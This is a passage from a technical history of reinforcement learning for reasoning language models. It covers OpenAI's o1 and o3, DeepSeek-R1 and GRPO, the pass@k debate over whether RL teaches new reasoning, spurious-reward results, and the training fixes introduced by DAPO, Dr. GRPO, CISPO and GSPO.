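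| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2,092 |
| o1-ioi with the full strategy | 2,214 |
| o3 | 2,724 |

More than half of o1-ioi's improvement over o1 came from a simple filter that removed programs failing the example tests supplied with the problem. The rest of the hand-built strategy added 122 points. o3 scored 510 points higher than o1-ioi without that strategy, and under the Elo formula it would be expected to win about 95% of contests between the two.

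OpenAI also found that when an answer was hard to check, o3 often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, ran both programs on small random inputs and compared the outputs. No one had written this procedure into the system. It resembles part of the strategy that o1-ioi's designers had built by hand, and it addresses o1-ioi's main weakness.

This comparison is only a partly controlled experiment on scale, however. The problems and the submission limit were the same, but the o3 model in the IOI test had newer training data as well as more RL, and OpenAI ran it after the contest was over. The paper gives no compute totals for either system. Submitting the longest attempts is also a rule that people chose, though a very simple one. OpenAI reported no test of o3 with the old strategy, so the result shows that o3 could win gold without that strategy, but not that the strategy had become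 useless.

o3 also beat o1 outside contests, by 22.8 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. It used no special strategy. The paper attributes the gain to better reasoning and says OpenAI had trained o3 with significantly more compute.

### The April 2025 release

When OpenAI (2025) released o3 on 16 April, it said it had pushed "an additional order of magnitude in both training compute and inference-time reasoning" and still saw clear gains. The sentence comes from a passage about scaling RL, so it probably means about ten times o1's RL compute. But OpenAI never published o1's total, so o3's is also unknown and could be small or large relative to the compute used for pretraining.

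Besides using more compute, OpenAI used RL to teach o3 when to search the web, run code or examine an image while reasoning. o1-preview could not use any tools. McGrew told Sequoia Capital that the team had wanted tools from the start, but that adding them was difficult and took about six months. Some of o3's improvement must have come from this engineering, but the published results don't show how much.

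The released o3 was also a different model from the one in the December preview, so December's figures did not describe a model that customers could use. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) found that the released model scored 41% on the same 100 puzzles at its low setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting it returned answers to only 37 of them, too few for a fair score. OpenAI said the released version had less test-time compute available, had not been trained directly on the puzzles, and had been tuned for use as a product. Any of these could have lowered the score, so the drop is weak evidence about RL.

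### Was pretraining slowing down?

In November 2024 several news organisations reported that larger pretraining runs were producing disappointing gains. The Information, citing unnamed OpenAI employees, reported that the company's next large model, Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Sutskever, who had left OpenAI by then, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued.

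These reports came too late to explain OpenAI's decision, because o1-preview was already two months old and Brown had been convinced for about a year. But the worry behind them was older. In late 2021 Brown told Sutskever that pretraining would become unaffordable long before it produced superintelligence, and that a general method of reasoning would take a long time to find. Sutskever agreed that something more was needed but thought finding it might not be so hard. Many researchers at OpenAI also expected data to run out before computing power did. According to Brown, they first saw RL as a way to learn more from limited data, not as a way to use more compute at test time.

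McGrew says the returns to pretraining had always been logarithmic, as they appeared to be for RL, so his explanation holds even if pretraining had not stopped working. The two differed in what the next tenfold increase in compute would require. A pretraining run already occupied a whole data centre for months, and a much larger run had to wait years for a new data centre. Improvements in reasoning, by contrast, were arriving about every six months.

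Suppose, for illustration, that an RL run takes 1% as much compute as pretraining. Multiplying RL by ten would add compute equal to 9% of the pretraining run, while multiplying pretraining by ten would add 900%. A laboratory would therefore expand RL first, even if a tenfold increase in either gave the same gain. But after two such increases, RL would use as much compute as pretraining, and expanding it further would no longer take less compute than expanding pretraining. McGrew similarly expected progress in reasoning to slow as laboratories used up the easy improvements.

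o1 probably influenced other companies more than the news reports about pretraining did. Brown's former colleague, who had thought OpenAI was exaggerating, told him that people at the rival laboratory had redirected their whole research agenda in response to the announcement. The story is second-hand and concerns one unnamed company, but it describes researchers responding to a demonstration two months before those reports appeared.

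OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1's chains of thought, and listed "competitive advantage" among its reasons for hiding the rest. Rivals knew that RL on chains of thought worked, and roughly how performance improved with compute, but they had to work out the training method themselves.

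## DeepSeek-R1 and the dispute over what it showed, 2024 to 2026

On 20 January 2025, four months after OpenAI released o1-preview, DeepSeek released R1, a model that roughly matched o1 on maths and programming. DeepSeek published the model's parameters and a description of the training, so OpenAI's rivals no longer had to guess at the method. DeepSeek had trained R1 with an RL algorithm that was almost a year old.

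### GRPO

In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced GRPO while training a 7-billion-parameter maths model. They wanted to keep PPO's clipped updates but drop its critic. A critic is usually about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train on maths, because it has to predict the result at every token of an answer when only the last token earns a reward.

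For $G$ answers to the same question, GRPO gives answer $i$ the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Suppose the policy gives eight answers and two are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each right answer gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Other groups of eight give these advantages:

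| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |

Training strongly reinforces a rare correct answer and discourages a rare wrong one just as strongly. If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, the policy learns nothing from them. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) describes one remedy, which is to keep only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer.

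The full objective puts these advantages into PPO's formula:

$$J = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)-\beta\,\text{KL}$$

Here $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is PPO's probability ratio for token $t$ of that answer. The KL penalty is subtracted directly from the objective, whereas in PPO it was subtracted from the reward. Researchers later found that dividing by the standard deviation and by the length had side effects, and they removed these divisions in some versions.

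The first GRPO run used about 144,000 questions related to GSM8K and MATH, with 64 answers per question and at most 1,024 tokens per answer. The reward still came from a learned model, though one trained on answers marked right or wrong. RL raised the score on MATH from 46.8% to 51.7% and on GSM8K from 82.9% to 88.2%.

Most of the MATH score came from the stages before RL. The programming model that Shao and colleagues started from scored about 12.5%. Further pretraining, more than half of it on mathematical web pages, raised the score to 36.2%, and training on worked solutions raised it to 46.8%. RL then added five points, compared with 24 from the extra pretraining. The stages used very different amounts of compute, so these gains are not a fair comparison of the methods, but they do favour the explanation that most of the improvement came from better base models.

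GRPO's own contribution also looks smaller in a later comparison. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek trained a 16-billion-parameter model on MATH with both GRPO and PPO. PPO did much worse with a setting called λ at its usual value of 0.95, but nearly caught up when DeepSeek raised it to 1. This setting controls how much PPO relies on the critic's predictions partway through an answer. Those predictions are especially poor when the model revises earlier steps in a long answer. At 1, PPO uses the final result and keeps the critic only as a baseline. A researcher with enough compute to run a critic, and the skill to tune it, would therefore have got similar results, though GRPO needed less compute and was harder to get wrong.

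### Rewards without a reward model

The term "RL with verifiable rewards", the usual name for training on checkable answers, dates from November 2024. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits it to Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, whose *Tulu 3* described a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The team started from Meta's Llama 3.1 and trained in three stages: imitation, DPO, and PPO with checkable rewards. The last stage rewarded correct answers to maths problems and compliance with instructions that a program could verify, such as a length limit. It was still a small final refinement, adding about three points on GSM8K and two on MATH for the 8-billion-parameter model.

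DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying RL directly to a base model, V3-Base, using GRPO. V3-Base has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek used a short template to tell the model to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The reward had two parts, one for a correct answer and one for following the format. DeepSeek gave no advice on how to reason, so that it could see what the model would do without it.

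DeepSeek's reasoning problems included 26,000 in maths, 17,000 programming contest questions, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. The company excluded mathematical proofs because no simple program could mark them. For programming problems whose tests were not public, it had an older model write test cases. It discarded any that correct programs failed, then kept those of the rest that incorrect programs failed.

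During training, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to over 70%, and its accuracy on the hardest of MATH's five levels rose from about 55% to 90%. Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward did not depend on length. R1-Zero also began to recheck its own work, which Llama 2 had not done in Meta's similar experiment. In one example, an intermediate version stopped halfway through an equation, wrote of an "aha moment", and started over.

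DeepSeek counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" in the answers and found five to seven times as many as at the start of training. The answers had also become much longer, so the count alone doesn't show that the model reflected more per page. Better evidence comes from the word "wait", which was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common after step 8,000.

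The web text used to train a base model includes examples of people correcting themselves, and it also includes AI-generated text. DeepSeek acknowledges that V3-Base's training data included many web pages with answers generated by OpenAI's models, but says it did not add such text on purpose. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the company also told the paper's referees that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples. The dates support a narrower claim, that V3-Base could not have learned o1's style of reasoning from ordinary web pages, because DeepSeek gives the model a knowledge cutoff of July 2024, two months before o1-preview came out. It could still have learned a good deal from those pages about solving problems step by step.

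### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. DeepSeek used it to produce training data for a more usable model, R1, in four stages:

1. Have R1-Zero solve thousands of problems, keep readable solutions with right answers, and have people and another model rewrite them in a conversational style. Fine-tune V3-Base on the results.
2. Run RL on reasoning problems, with an added reward for staying in one language.
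3. Use the new model to generate about 600,000 correct solutions, add 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks, and fine-tune V3-Base again on all of them.
4. Run RL once more on a mixture of tasks, with checks for reasoning and learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness.

DeepSeek published scores after every stage. In this table, CNMO is a Chinese high-school maths contest, and AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's reply to a reference reply:

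| Model | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 | Codeforces rating | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 88.1% | 1,444 | 24.7% |
| After stage 1 | 59.0% | 58.0% | 1,534 | 50.1% |
| After stage 2 | 74.0% | 73.9% | 1,687 | 55.8% |
| After stage 3 | 78.1% | 77.3% | 1,746 | 62.1% |
| R1, after stage 4 | 79.8% | 78.8% | 2,029 | 87.6% |

Teaching the model to write readable solutions lowered its AIME score by 19 points, most of which RL then recovered. On the Chinese contest, R1 still scored below R1-Zero. The extra stages mainly made R1 a better assistant and programmer, and also made it chatty. R1-Zero tends to write "we" or use no pronoun, while R1 writes "I" because DeepSeek thought users would like it. DeepSeek warns that these vivid traces mostly reflect the company's own choices and might make users trust the model too much.

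The old problem with learned rewards remained. When DeepSeek trained against its helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces fell. DeepSeek therefore limited RL on tasks without a reliable check to hundreds of steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero.

### Two versions of the paper, and the price

DeepSeek posted a preprint on R1 in January 2025, and *Nature* published a revised, peer-reviewed version in September as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The two versions differ on the most quoted result, R1-Zero's final AIME score. The preprint gives 71.0% for single answers and 86.7% for the most common of 64 answers. The *Nature* version gives 77.9% for single answers, as does Nature Asia's press release. Both versions give R1's score as 79.8%.

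AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so the difference is about two questions. But it matters for the comparison between the models, because R1 beats R1-Zero by almost nine points in the preprint and by only two in the *Nature* version. The smaller gap makes it much less likely that the human-written material mattered a lot for maths, which a reader of the preprint could reasonably have concluded. The *Nature* version also reports that DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length late in R1-Zero's run, after which scores and answer lengths jumped. The extra points may have come from this change.

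The preprint gave no price for the RL. The revised paper puts the total for R1 at $294,000, assuming that an Nvidia H800 chip rents for $2 an hour:

| Part of the work | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |

At that price, each of R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts cost about four cents, including the updates. The $294,000 leaves out salaries, earlier experiments on other chips, and the base model, on which Scientific American says DeepSeek spent about $6 million. The RL added about 5% to the cost of the base model, which, as with InstructGPT, left plenty of room for larger RL runs.

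*DeepSeek-R1* also includes a rare explanation of why a company funded a larger run. DeepSeek first experimented with a 30-billion-parameter model, and the promising results "allowed us to confidently scale up" to the full-sized one. The proposed cycle depends on this link between early results and larger runs. DeepSeek wrote the explanation after the large run had succeeded, but there is no obvious reason to doubt it.

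### Kimi k1.5 and the rush to copy

On the day R1 came out, another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, announced Kimi k1.5. The model scored 77.5% on AIME 2024 and 96.2% on a 500-problem subset of MATH, close to R1's 79.8% and 97.3%. Like DeepSeek, Moonshot rewarded final answers and used no critic, tree search or reward for individual steps. Moonshot argued that a critic would penalize a wrong turn as soon as it happened, even though a wrong turn can be worth taking if the model notices the mistake and recovers.

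The two projects also differed. Moonshot fine-tuned its model on examples of long reasoning before starting RL, used its own update rule in place of GRPO, and allowed up to 128,000 tokens of context. To avoid waiting for the longest answers, its system could pause a rollout and finish it in a later step. Moonshot also penalised needless length, and its model could read images. The companies' similar results with different algorithms suggest that GRPO's details were not decisive. Both had a strong base model, problems with checkable answers and room for long answers.

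R1 had much more influence on research, largely because others could use it. DeepSeek released R1-Zero, R1 and six smaller models under a permissive licence, so a university group could download a reasoning model that it could not have afforded to train. DeepSeek had fine-tuned the smaller models on R1's 800,000 examples. Training a model on another model's answers like this is called distillation, and it worked better than RL for small models. A distilled 32-billion-parameter model reached 72.6% on AIME, while RL applied directly to the same base model reached 47.0%.

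The published method was also simple. It needed a base model, a list of problems with answers, a program to check the model's answers, and an algorithm with one network fewer than PPO. The preprint listed process reward models and tree search among DeepSeek's unsuccessful attempts, which saved others from starting with them. DeepSeek did not publish its training data, but the GSM8K and MATH problem sets were already public, as were strong base models such as Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family.

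A study from April 2025 tested RL-trained models that five other public projects had already released that year. By September, people had downloaded R1 from the Hugging Face platform 10.9 million times. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told the magazine that R1 might have inspired "almost all work in 2025 so far" on RL for language models. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the paper's referees, thought replications had made it fairly clear that pure RL could produce very high performance. Public access also let sceptics question what RL had taught the models.

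### What a model can do in 256 attempts

The April study was by Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Its measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers to a problem is right. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each try,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Researchers don't know $p$ in practice, so they draw $n$ answers, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute the chance that $k$ answers chosen at random from the $n$ include at least one correct answer, which is $1-\binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. With four answers, one of them correct, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5.

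Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. At large $k$, the measure shows which problems a model can solve at all within that many tries. An invented example with two problems shows how the two can move in opposite directions:

| | Solves problem A | Solves problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% of tries | 1% of tries | 10.5% | 96% |
| After RL | 90% of tries | never | 45% | 50% |

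RL made this model over four times as accurate on a single try, but the model can no longer solve a problem that the base model could.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. For maths, they compared Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama with versions that another group had trained using GRPO on GSM8K and MATH. On six benchmarks, the RL-trained models led when $k$ was small, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of tries. At $k$ = 128, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead of its RL-trained version on the Minerva benchmark. Two other RL-trained models, chosen because they did well on AIME, started nearly 30 points ahead, but their base models eventually overtook them too.

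The base models got no worked examples in their prompts, which should have put them at a disadvantage. Tests on programming and on maths with images gave the same pattern. On AIME, the base model could solve nearly every problem that its RL-trained version could.

They also trained models themselves, using 2,000 competition problems and eight answers per problem. Pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 gradually fell. Increasing the number of answers per problem to 32 helped slightly. Six RL algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, gave almost the same result. The trained model's pass@1 was 42.6 points below the base model's pass@256 with the best algorithm and 43.9 points below with the worst. Unlike the RL-trained models, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1's answers beat its base model at every $k$, so the small model was capable of learning skills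 that RL had not produced.

Yue and colleagues concluded that RL makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but does not teach it new ways to reason. Earlier papers had reported similar evidence. Havrilla and colleagues found that PPO made little difference to the number of problems a model solved in 96 attempts. In the paper that introduced GRPO, Shao and colleagues reported that RL improved majority-vote accuracy but did not change pass@k. They suggested that RL was "boosting the correct response" among those the model already gave, without improving its fundamental capabilities.

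Even if that is right, RL is still valuable. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time needs about 230 tries to have the same chance of success as one try from a model that solves it 90% of the time. Someone then has to recognise the right answer among those tries, and OpenAI's work on o1-ioi had shown how hard that can be with thousands of programs to choose from.

The stronger claim, that every reasoning path in the trained model already exists in the base model, has weaker evidence. For two AIME problems, with 16 answers to each, Yue and colleagues measured how predictable the trained model's answers were to the base model. They were about as predictable as the base model's own more typical answers. Pass@k also depends on how many answers are sampled. In the example above, a model that solves problem B once in 10,000 tries would have a pass@256 of only 2.5% on it, and look almost the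 same as one that never solves it.

### Lucky answers and longer runs

An AIME answer is always a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of getting the right answer at least once in 1,024 tries. Models don't guess at random, but a large $k$ gives them many chances to reach the right answer through bad reasoning. This might help base models most, because their answers vary more.

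Wen and colleagues made this objection in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025). They counted a problem as solved only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct, and used another language model to judge the reasoning. Under this stricter count, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with RL stayed ahead of its base model on recent AIME problems up to 1,024 tries.

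Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection that base models were reaching correct answers by luck, and read some of the reasoning themselves. On the hardest GSM8K questions that the models could solve, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 out of 25, and the RL-trained model for 23 out of 25. On AIME the numbers were 5 out of 6 and 4 out of 6, too few questions to settle much. Their programming results are stronger evidence. A program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck, so luck can't explain why the curves crossed there as well. The starting models in the programming experiments were not true base models, however, since they had already been trained on instructions or on R1's answers. Luck probably inflated the base models' scores on AIME without creating the whole effect.

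The runs may also have been too short. Yue and colleagues left open whether more RL would eventually make a model surpass its base model. One of the programming models they tested had trained for 832 steps, less than a tenth as many as R1-Zero. In May 2025 Liu and colleagues at Nvidia published *ProRL*, in which they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems in maths, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. They kept a KL penalty but periodically reset its reference model so that the policy could keep changing.

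On some logic puzzles, the trained model often solved problems that the starting model had failed in every attempt, but on several maths benchmarks, pass@k at large $k$ stayed flat or fell, much as in the April study. Training expanded the range of problems the model could solve most where the starting model had been weakest. This makes sense if the starting model, which was distilled from R1, had already seen a lot of competition maths and very few of these puzzles. It also means that the maths benchmarks most researchers were using were a poor place to look for new abilities.

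### Rewards decided by a coin

In mid-2025 a result from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI made many earlier findings harder to interpret. Rulin Shao and colleagues, in *Spurious Rewards* (2025), trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that had nothing to do with being right. On the 500-problem subset of MATH, the gains were:

| Reward given for | Gain in percentage points |
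|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 |
| Agreeing with the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing, since the reward was random | 21.4 |
| Using the right format | 13.8 |

Training with random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain from real ones. With Llama and OLMo models, most of the meaningless rewards did little or nothing, while real rewards still helped.

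A random reward carries no information about the answer, so its average effect on the policy should be zero, but the clipping in GRPO introduces a bias. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, a token with probability 0.01 is capped at 0.012, while a token at 0.9 has a cap of 1.08, which no probability can reach, so clipping never limits its rise. Over many updates, the policy shifts further towards what it already tended to do. When Shao's team removed the effect of clipping, the gains from random rewards disappeared.

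This Qwen model already often worked through maths problems by writing Python code, even when it could not run the code, and it was more accurate when it did so. Training raised the share of such answers from 65% to over 90%, even with random rewards. Other model families lacked this tendency or were not helped by it.

Some of the Qwen scores may also reflect memorized problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH problem, and it completed more than half of them word for word. It could not do this with problems published after its release. On newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards helped but random ones no longer did.

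These results don't show that RL with real rewards is ineffective. R1-Zero, which began from a different base model, gained about 60 points on AIME. But they do cast doubt on the many experiments that used a small Qwen model and a familiar maths test. If random rewards produce a gain of 21 points there, an algorithm that gains 25 may have taught the model very little. A convincing study would include more than one model family, a random reward for comparison, and problems newer than the model. The criticism also applies to the April study, which included a Llama model but compared its six algorithms only on Qwen.

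### Where the dispute stood in 2026

Both positions still had supporters in 2026. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) reviews studies in which pass@k fell after RL and others in which it rose substantially. It argues that both could happen because RL improves small steps that the model can already do, and a long problem may need many of them.

Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It will solve the problem about once in a million tries, so even pass@256 will be close to zero. If RL on easier problems makes each step 95% reliable, the model will solve the long problem 36% of the time. It could already do each step some of the time, but now it can solve a problem that was practically out of reach. The 2025 paper *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* found something similar with invented text functions. Models that had learned the individual functions,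 and then practised combining two of them through RL, could then combine more than two.

This also helps to explain why easier problems can get a run that earns no reward to start learning, as they did in Prakash and Buvanesh's path-finding puzzle. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes a curriculum for the same reason. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) tested the idea with small models whose pretraining the researchers fully controlled. RL raised pass@128 when the problems were slightly too hard for the model, but not when pretraining had already covered them or when they were far too hard.

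So the April conclusion, that a base model sets an upper limit on what RL can achieve, is probably wrong as a general claim. It has held up well for short runs on maths problems that the base model already has some ability to solve. Much of the published work on RL in 2025 consisted of such runs, but they are weak evidence about the largest commercial runs, which use harder and more varied tasks. Outsiders can also rarely test the commercial models as they were before RL.

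Researchers had meanwhile turned to where in an answer the RL-trained model differs from the base model. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026) is subtitled "A Few Decisions the Base Model Would Not Make". If RL does work this way, the predictability test from the April study would have missed it. For example, a 5,000-token answer might be entirely typical of the base model except for three tokens, each a decision to which the base model gives a probability of 1%. Those three tokens would raise the usual measure of surprise, which is averaged over the whole answer, by only about 0.3%, even though the base model would make all three decisions only once in a million tries.

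## Fixes that kept longer training runs stable, 2025 and 2026

DeepSeek had published its method, but other groups struggled to reproduce its scores. Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University ran plain GRPO on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B and reached 30% on AIME 2024, compared with the 47% DeepSeek had reached with RL on the same base model. Their paper, *DAPO* (2025), traces the gap to several faults in the training and describes a fix for each. They also released their code and data.

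### Policies that stopped exploring

The first fault was entropy collapse. Entropy measures how spread out a policy's probabilities are. A choice between two equally likely tokens has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice split 99 to 1 has 0.08 bits. In ByteDance's early runs, entropy fell quickly, and the policy's sixteen attempts at some questions became nearly identical. Identical attempts earn identical scores, so the policy had little to learn from them.

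The ByteDance team blamed PPO's clip. As in the experiments with random rewards, its usual upper limit of 1.2 holds back rare tokens but not common ones, so common tokens can become dominant before rare ones catch up. DAPO raises the upper limit to 1.28 but keeps the lower one at 0.8, because loosening the lower limit would let training push the probability of rare tokens to zero. If the clip were the only constraint, a token's probability would take 22 batches to rise from 1% to 50% under the old limit and 16 under the new one.

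The second fault was wasted prompts. As the policy improves, it answers more questions correctly on all sixteen attempts, and those groups have an advantage of zero. Fewer questions then contribute to each update, so the updates get noisier. DAPO keeps sampling questions until it has a full batch of 512 whose attempts include both right and wrong answers. If half the questions give uniform scores, it has to try about 1,024. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) warns about this extra sampling. ByteDance argues that a few very long answers take up most of the generation time anyway, so sampling more questions need not slow a step much.

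Two other changes dealt with answers that ran past the length limit. Plain GRPO marked them wrong, even when the reasoning was sound and the model had merely run out of room. DAPO first ignored such answers, then added a penalty that grows from 0 at 16,384 tokens to 1 at 20,480. The last change gave every token in a group the same weight. ByteDance added the changes one at a time:

| Version | AIME 2024 |
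|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% |
| Ignore answers cut off by the limit | 36% |
| Looser upper clip | 38% |
| Gradual penalty for overlong answers | 41% |
| Equal weight for every token | 42% |
| Filter out questions with uniform scores | 50% |

Handling the length limit properly added nine points here and filtering added eight, while the looser clip, one of DAPO's best-known ideas, added only two. Each gain was measured with the earlier changes already in place, so a different order might have given different gains. The figures are also less certain because AIME has only 30 questions.

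DAPO scored 50%, compared with DeepSeek's 47%, using half as many training steps. The step count somewhat understates DAPO's computation because it leaves out the rollouts DAPO discards. ByteDance also used its own set of 17,000 problems, rewritten so that every answer was a whole number a program could check reliably, so some of the three-point lead may come from the data. DAPO's 20-point improvement over its own baseline is better evidence for the fixes.

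### Wrong answers that kept getting longer

Four days after DAPO, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identified two biases in GRPO's formula, one of which comes from dividing each answer's contribution by its length.

Suppose two answers in a group are wrong, one with 100 tokens and the other with 1,000, and both have an advantage of −0.58. Dividing by length gives each token of the short answer −0.0058 and each token of the long one −0.00058. Training therefore discourages stopping ten times as strongly as continuing at the point where the short answer stopped and the long one continued. As a result, the model learns to write longer wrong answers. Among correct answers, the bias favours shorter ones.

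The fix, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), divides by a constant instead, such as the maximum length. In an experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, GRPO's answers kept growing after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO prevented this and made wrong answers on the test problems much shorter, at about the same accuracy.

Some of the growth in the length of R1-Zero's answers, which many people took as a sign that it was learning to reflect, may therefore have been an unintended effect of the formula. Liu and colleagues also found that DeepSeek's base model already wrote things like "Aha" and "wait" before any RL. All five open-source PPO programs they checked made the same division as GRPO, although PPO's published formula doesn't contain it. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where every sequence has the same length and the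 division is harmless.

The other bias comes from dividing the advantages by the standard deviation. In a group of eight answers, this doubles the advantages when four are right and triples them when seven are. *What Broke & Why* (2026) criticizes the division because it gives questions the model almost always gets right or wrong more weight than questions with mixed results. Dr. GRPO drops this division too.

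Whether it was a mistake is less clear. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) cites a result that, for large groups and ignoring the clip, GRPO maximises

$$2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$$

where $p$ is the chance of solving a question, instead of $p$ itself. The slope of this function is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 10 at 1%. A small improvement on a question the model almost never solves is then worth five times as much as the same improvement on an even one. Someone who wants the model to learn hard problems might choose that deliberately. The trouble is that the function gives the same extra weight to questions the model already gets right 99% of the time.

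### Rare tokens and unstable experts

The Chinese company MiniMax had trouble getting GRPO to produce long reasoning. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes a model with 456 billion parameters, which uses 45.9 billion of them for each token. MiniMax found that words such as "However", "Recheck" and "Wait", which often begin a change of approach, were rare in its base model's answers. MiniMax made sixteen updates on each batch. When one of these words appeared in a successful answer, the first update could raise its probability past the clip's limit, and the clip then removed it from later updates on that batch.

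MiniMax's algorithm, CISPO, limits the weight on a token but never discards the token:

$$\text{update} = \min(r,\,1+\varepsilon)\;A\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$$

Here $r$ is PPO's probability ratio and $A$ is the advantage. Suppose the token "Wait" has a positive advantage and its probability has risen from 0.01 to 0.013, a ratio of 1.3. Even under DAPO's looser clipping limit of 1.28, the token no longer contributes to the gradient. CISPO with the same limit would multiply the token's update by 1.28 and keep reinforcing it.

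CISPO matched DAPO's AIME score in half as many steps when training Qwen2.5-32B on ByteDance's problem set. MiniMax says DAPO's looser clip was less effective with sixteen updates per batch. But ByteDance also used sixteen, so the number of updates can't be the whole reason.

A month later Alibaba's Qwen team published a different fix for collapsing runs in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which a small router sends each token through a few of many subnetworks. The team found that after a single update to a 30-billion-parameter model, about 10% of the experts handling the same text had changed. A token's probability could jump because it had gone through different experts, which made GRPO's ratios erratic. Some runs collapsed, and the team couldn't recover them even by going back to an earlier checkpoint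 and changing the settings.

The team's first workaround, Routing Replay, recorded which experts had handled each token and reused them during the update. That cost memory and communication. Their new algorithm, GSPO, uses one ratio for the whole answer:

$$s = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y|}$$

This is the geometric mean of the token ratios. In a 2,000-token answer, one token that has doubled in probability raises $s$ only to 1.00035, and another that has halved cancels the increase. Because $s$ changes so little, the clipping range has to be very narrow. The team used 0.9997 to 1.0004, and an answer that falls outside this range on the clipped side contributes nothing to the gradient.

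GSPO trained stably without Routing Replay and scored higher than GRPO with the same compute. Alibaba used it for its Qwen3 models. Zheng and colleagues argue that it works because the reward is given for the whole answer, so the correction should also apply to the whole answer. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tested this explanation by removing the sequence weights and keeping only the clip, on a model of the same size and type. The learning curves with and without the weights mostly overlapped, so GSPO's benefit probably came from the clip rather than the weighting that Zheng and colleagues emphasized.

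The results for CISPO and GSPO are also hard to reconcile. MiniMax attributed CISPO's gains to keeping every token, whereas GSPO clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO and learned faster. Both companies reported beating GRPO on their own systems, so discarding tokens can't be harmful in general. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) points out that GSPO's use of one ratio for a whole answer makes it harder to give individual tokens credit.

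### Two programs, one model

Most RL systems use one program to generate rollouts and another to train on them. Generation software such as vLLM is built for speed and performs the arithmetic differently from the training software. In August 2025, Yao, Liu and colleagues showed that the two can assign noticeably different probabilities to the same token, even with identical parameters. In extreme cases, one gave a token a probability near 1 and the other near 0. So researchers who thought they were training on the current policy's rollouts were using off-policy data.

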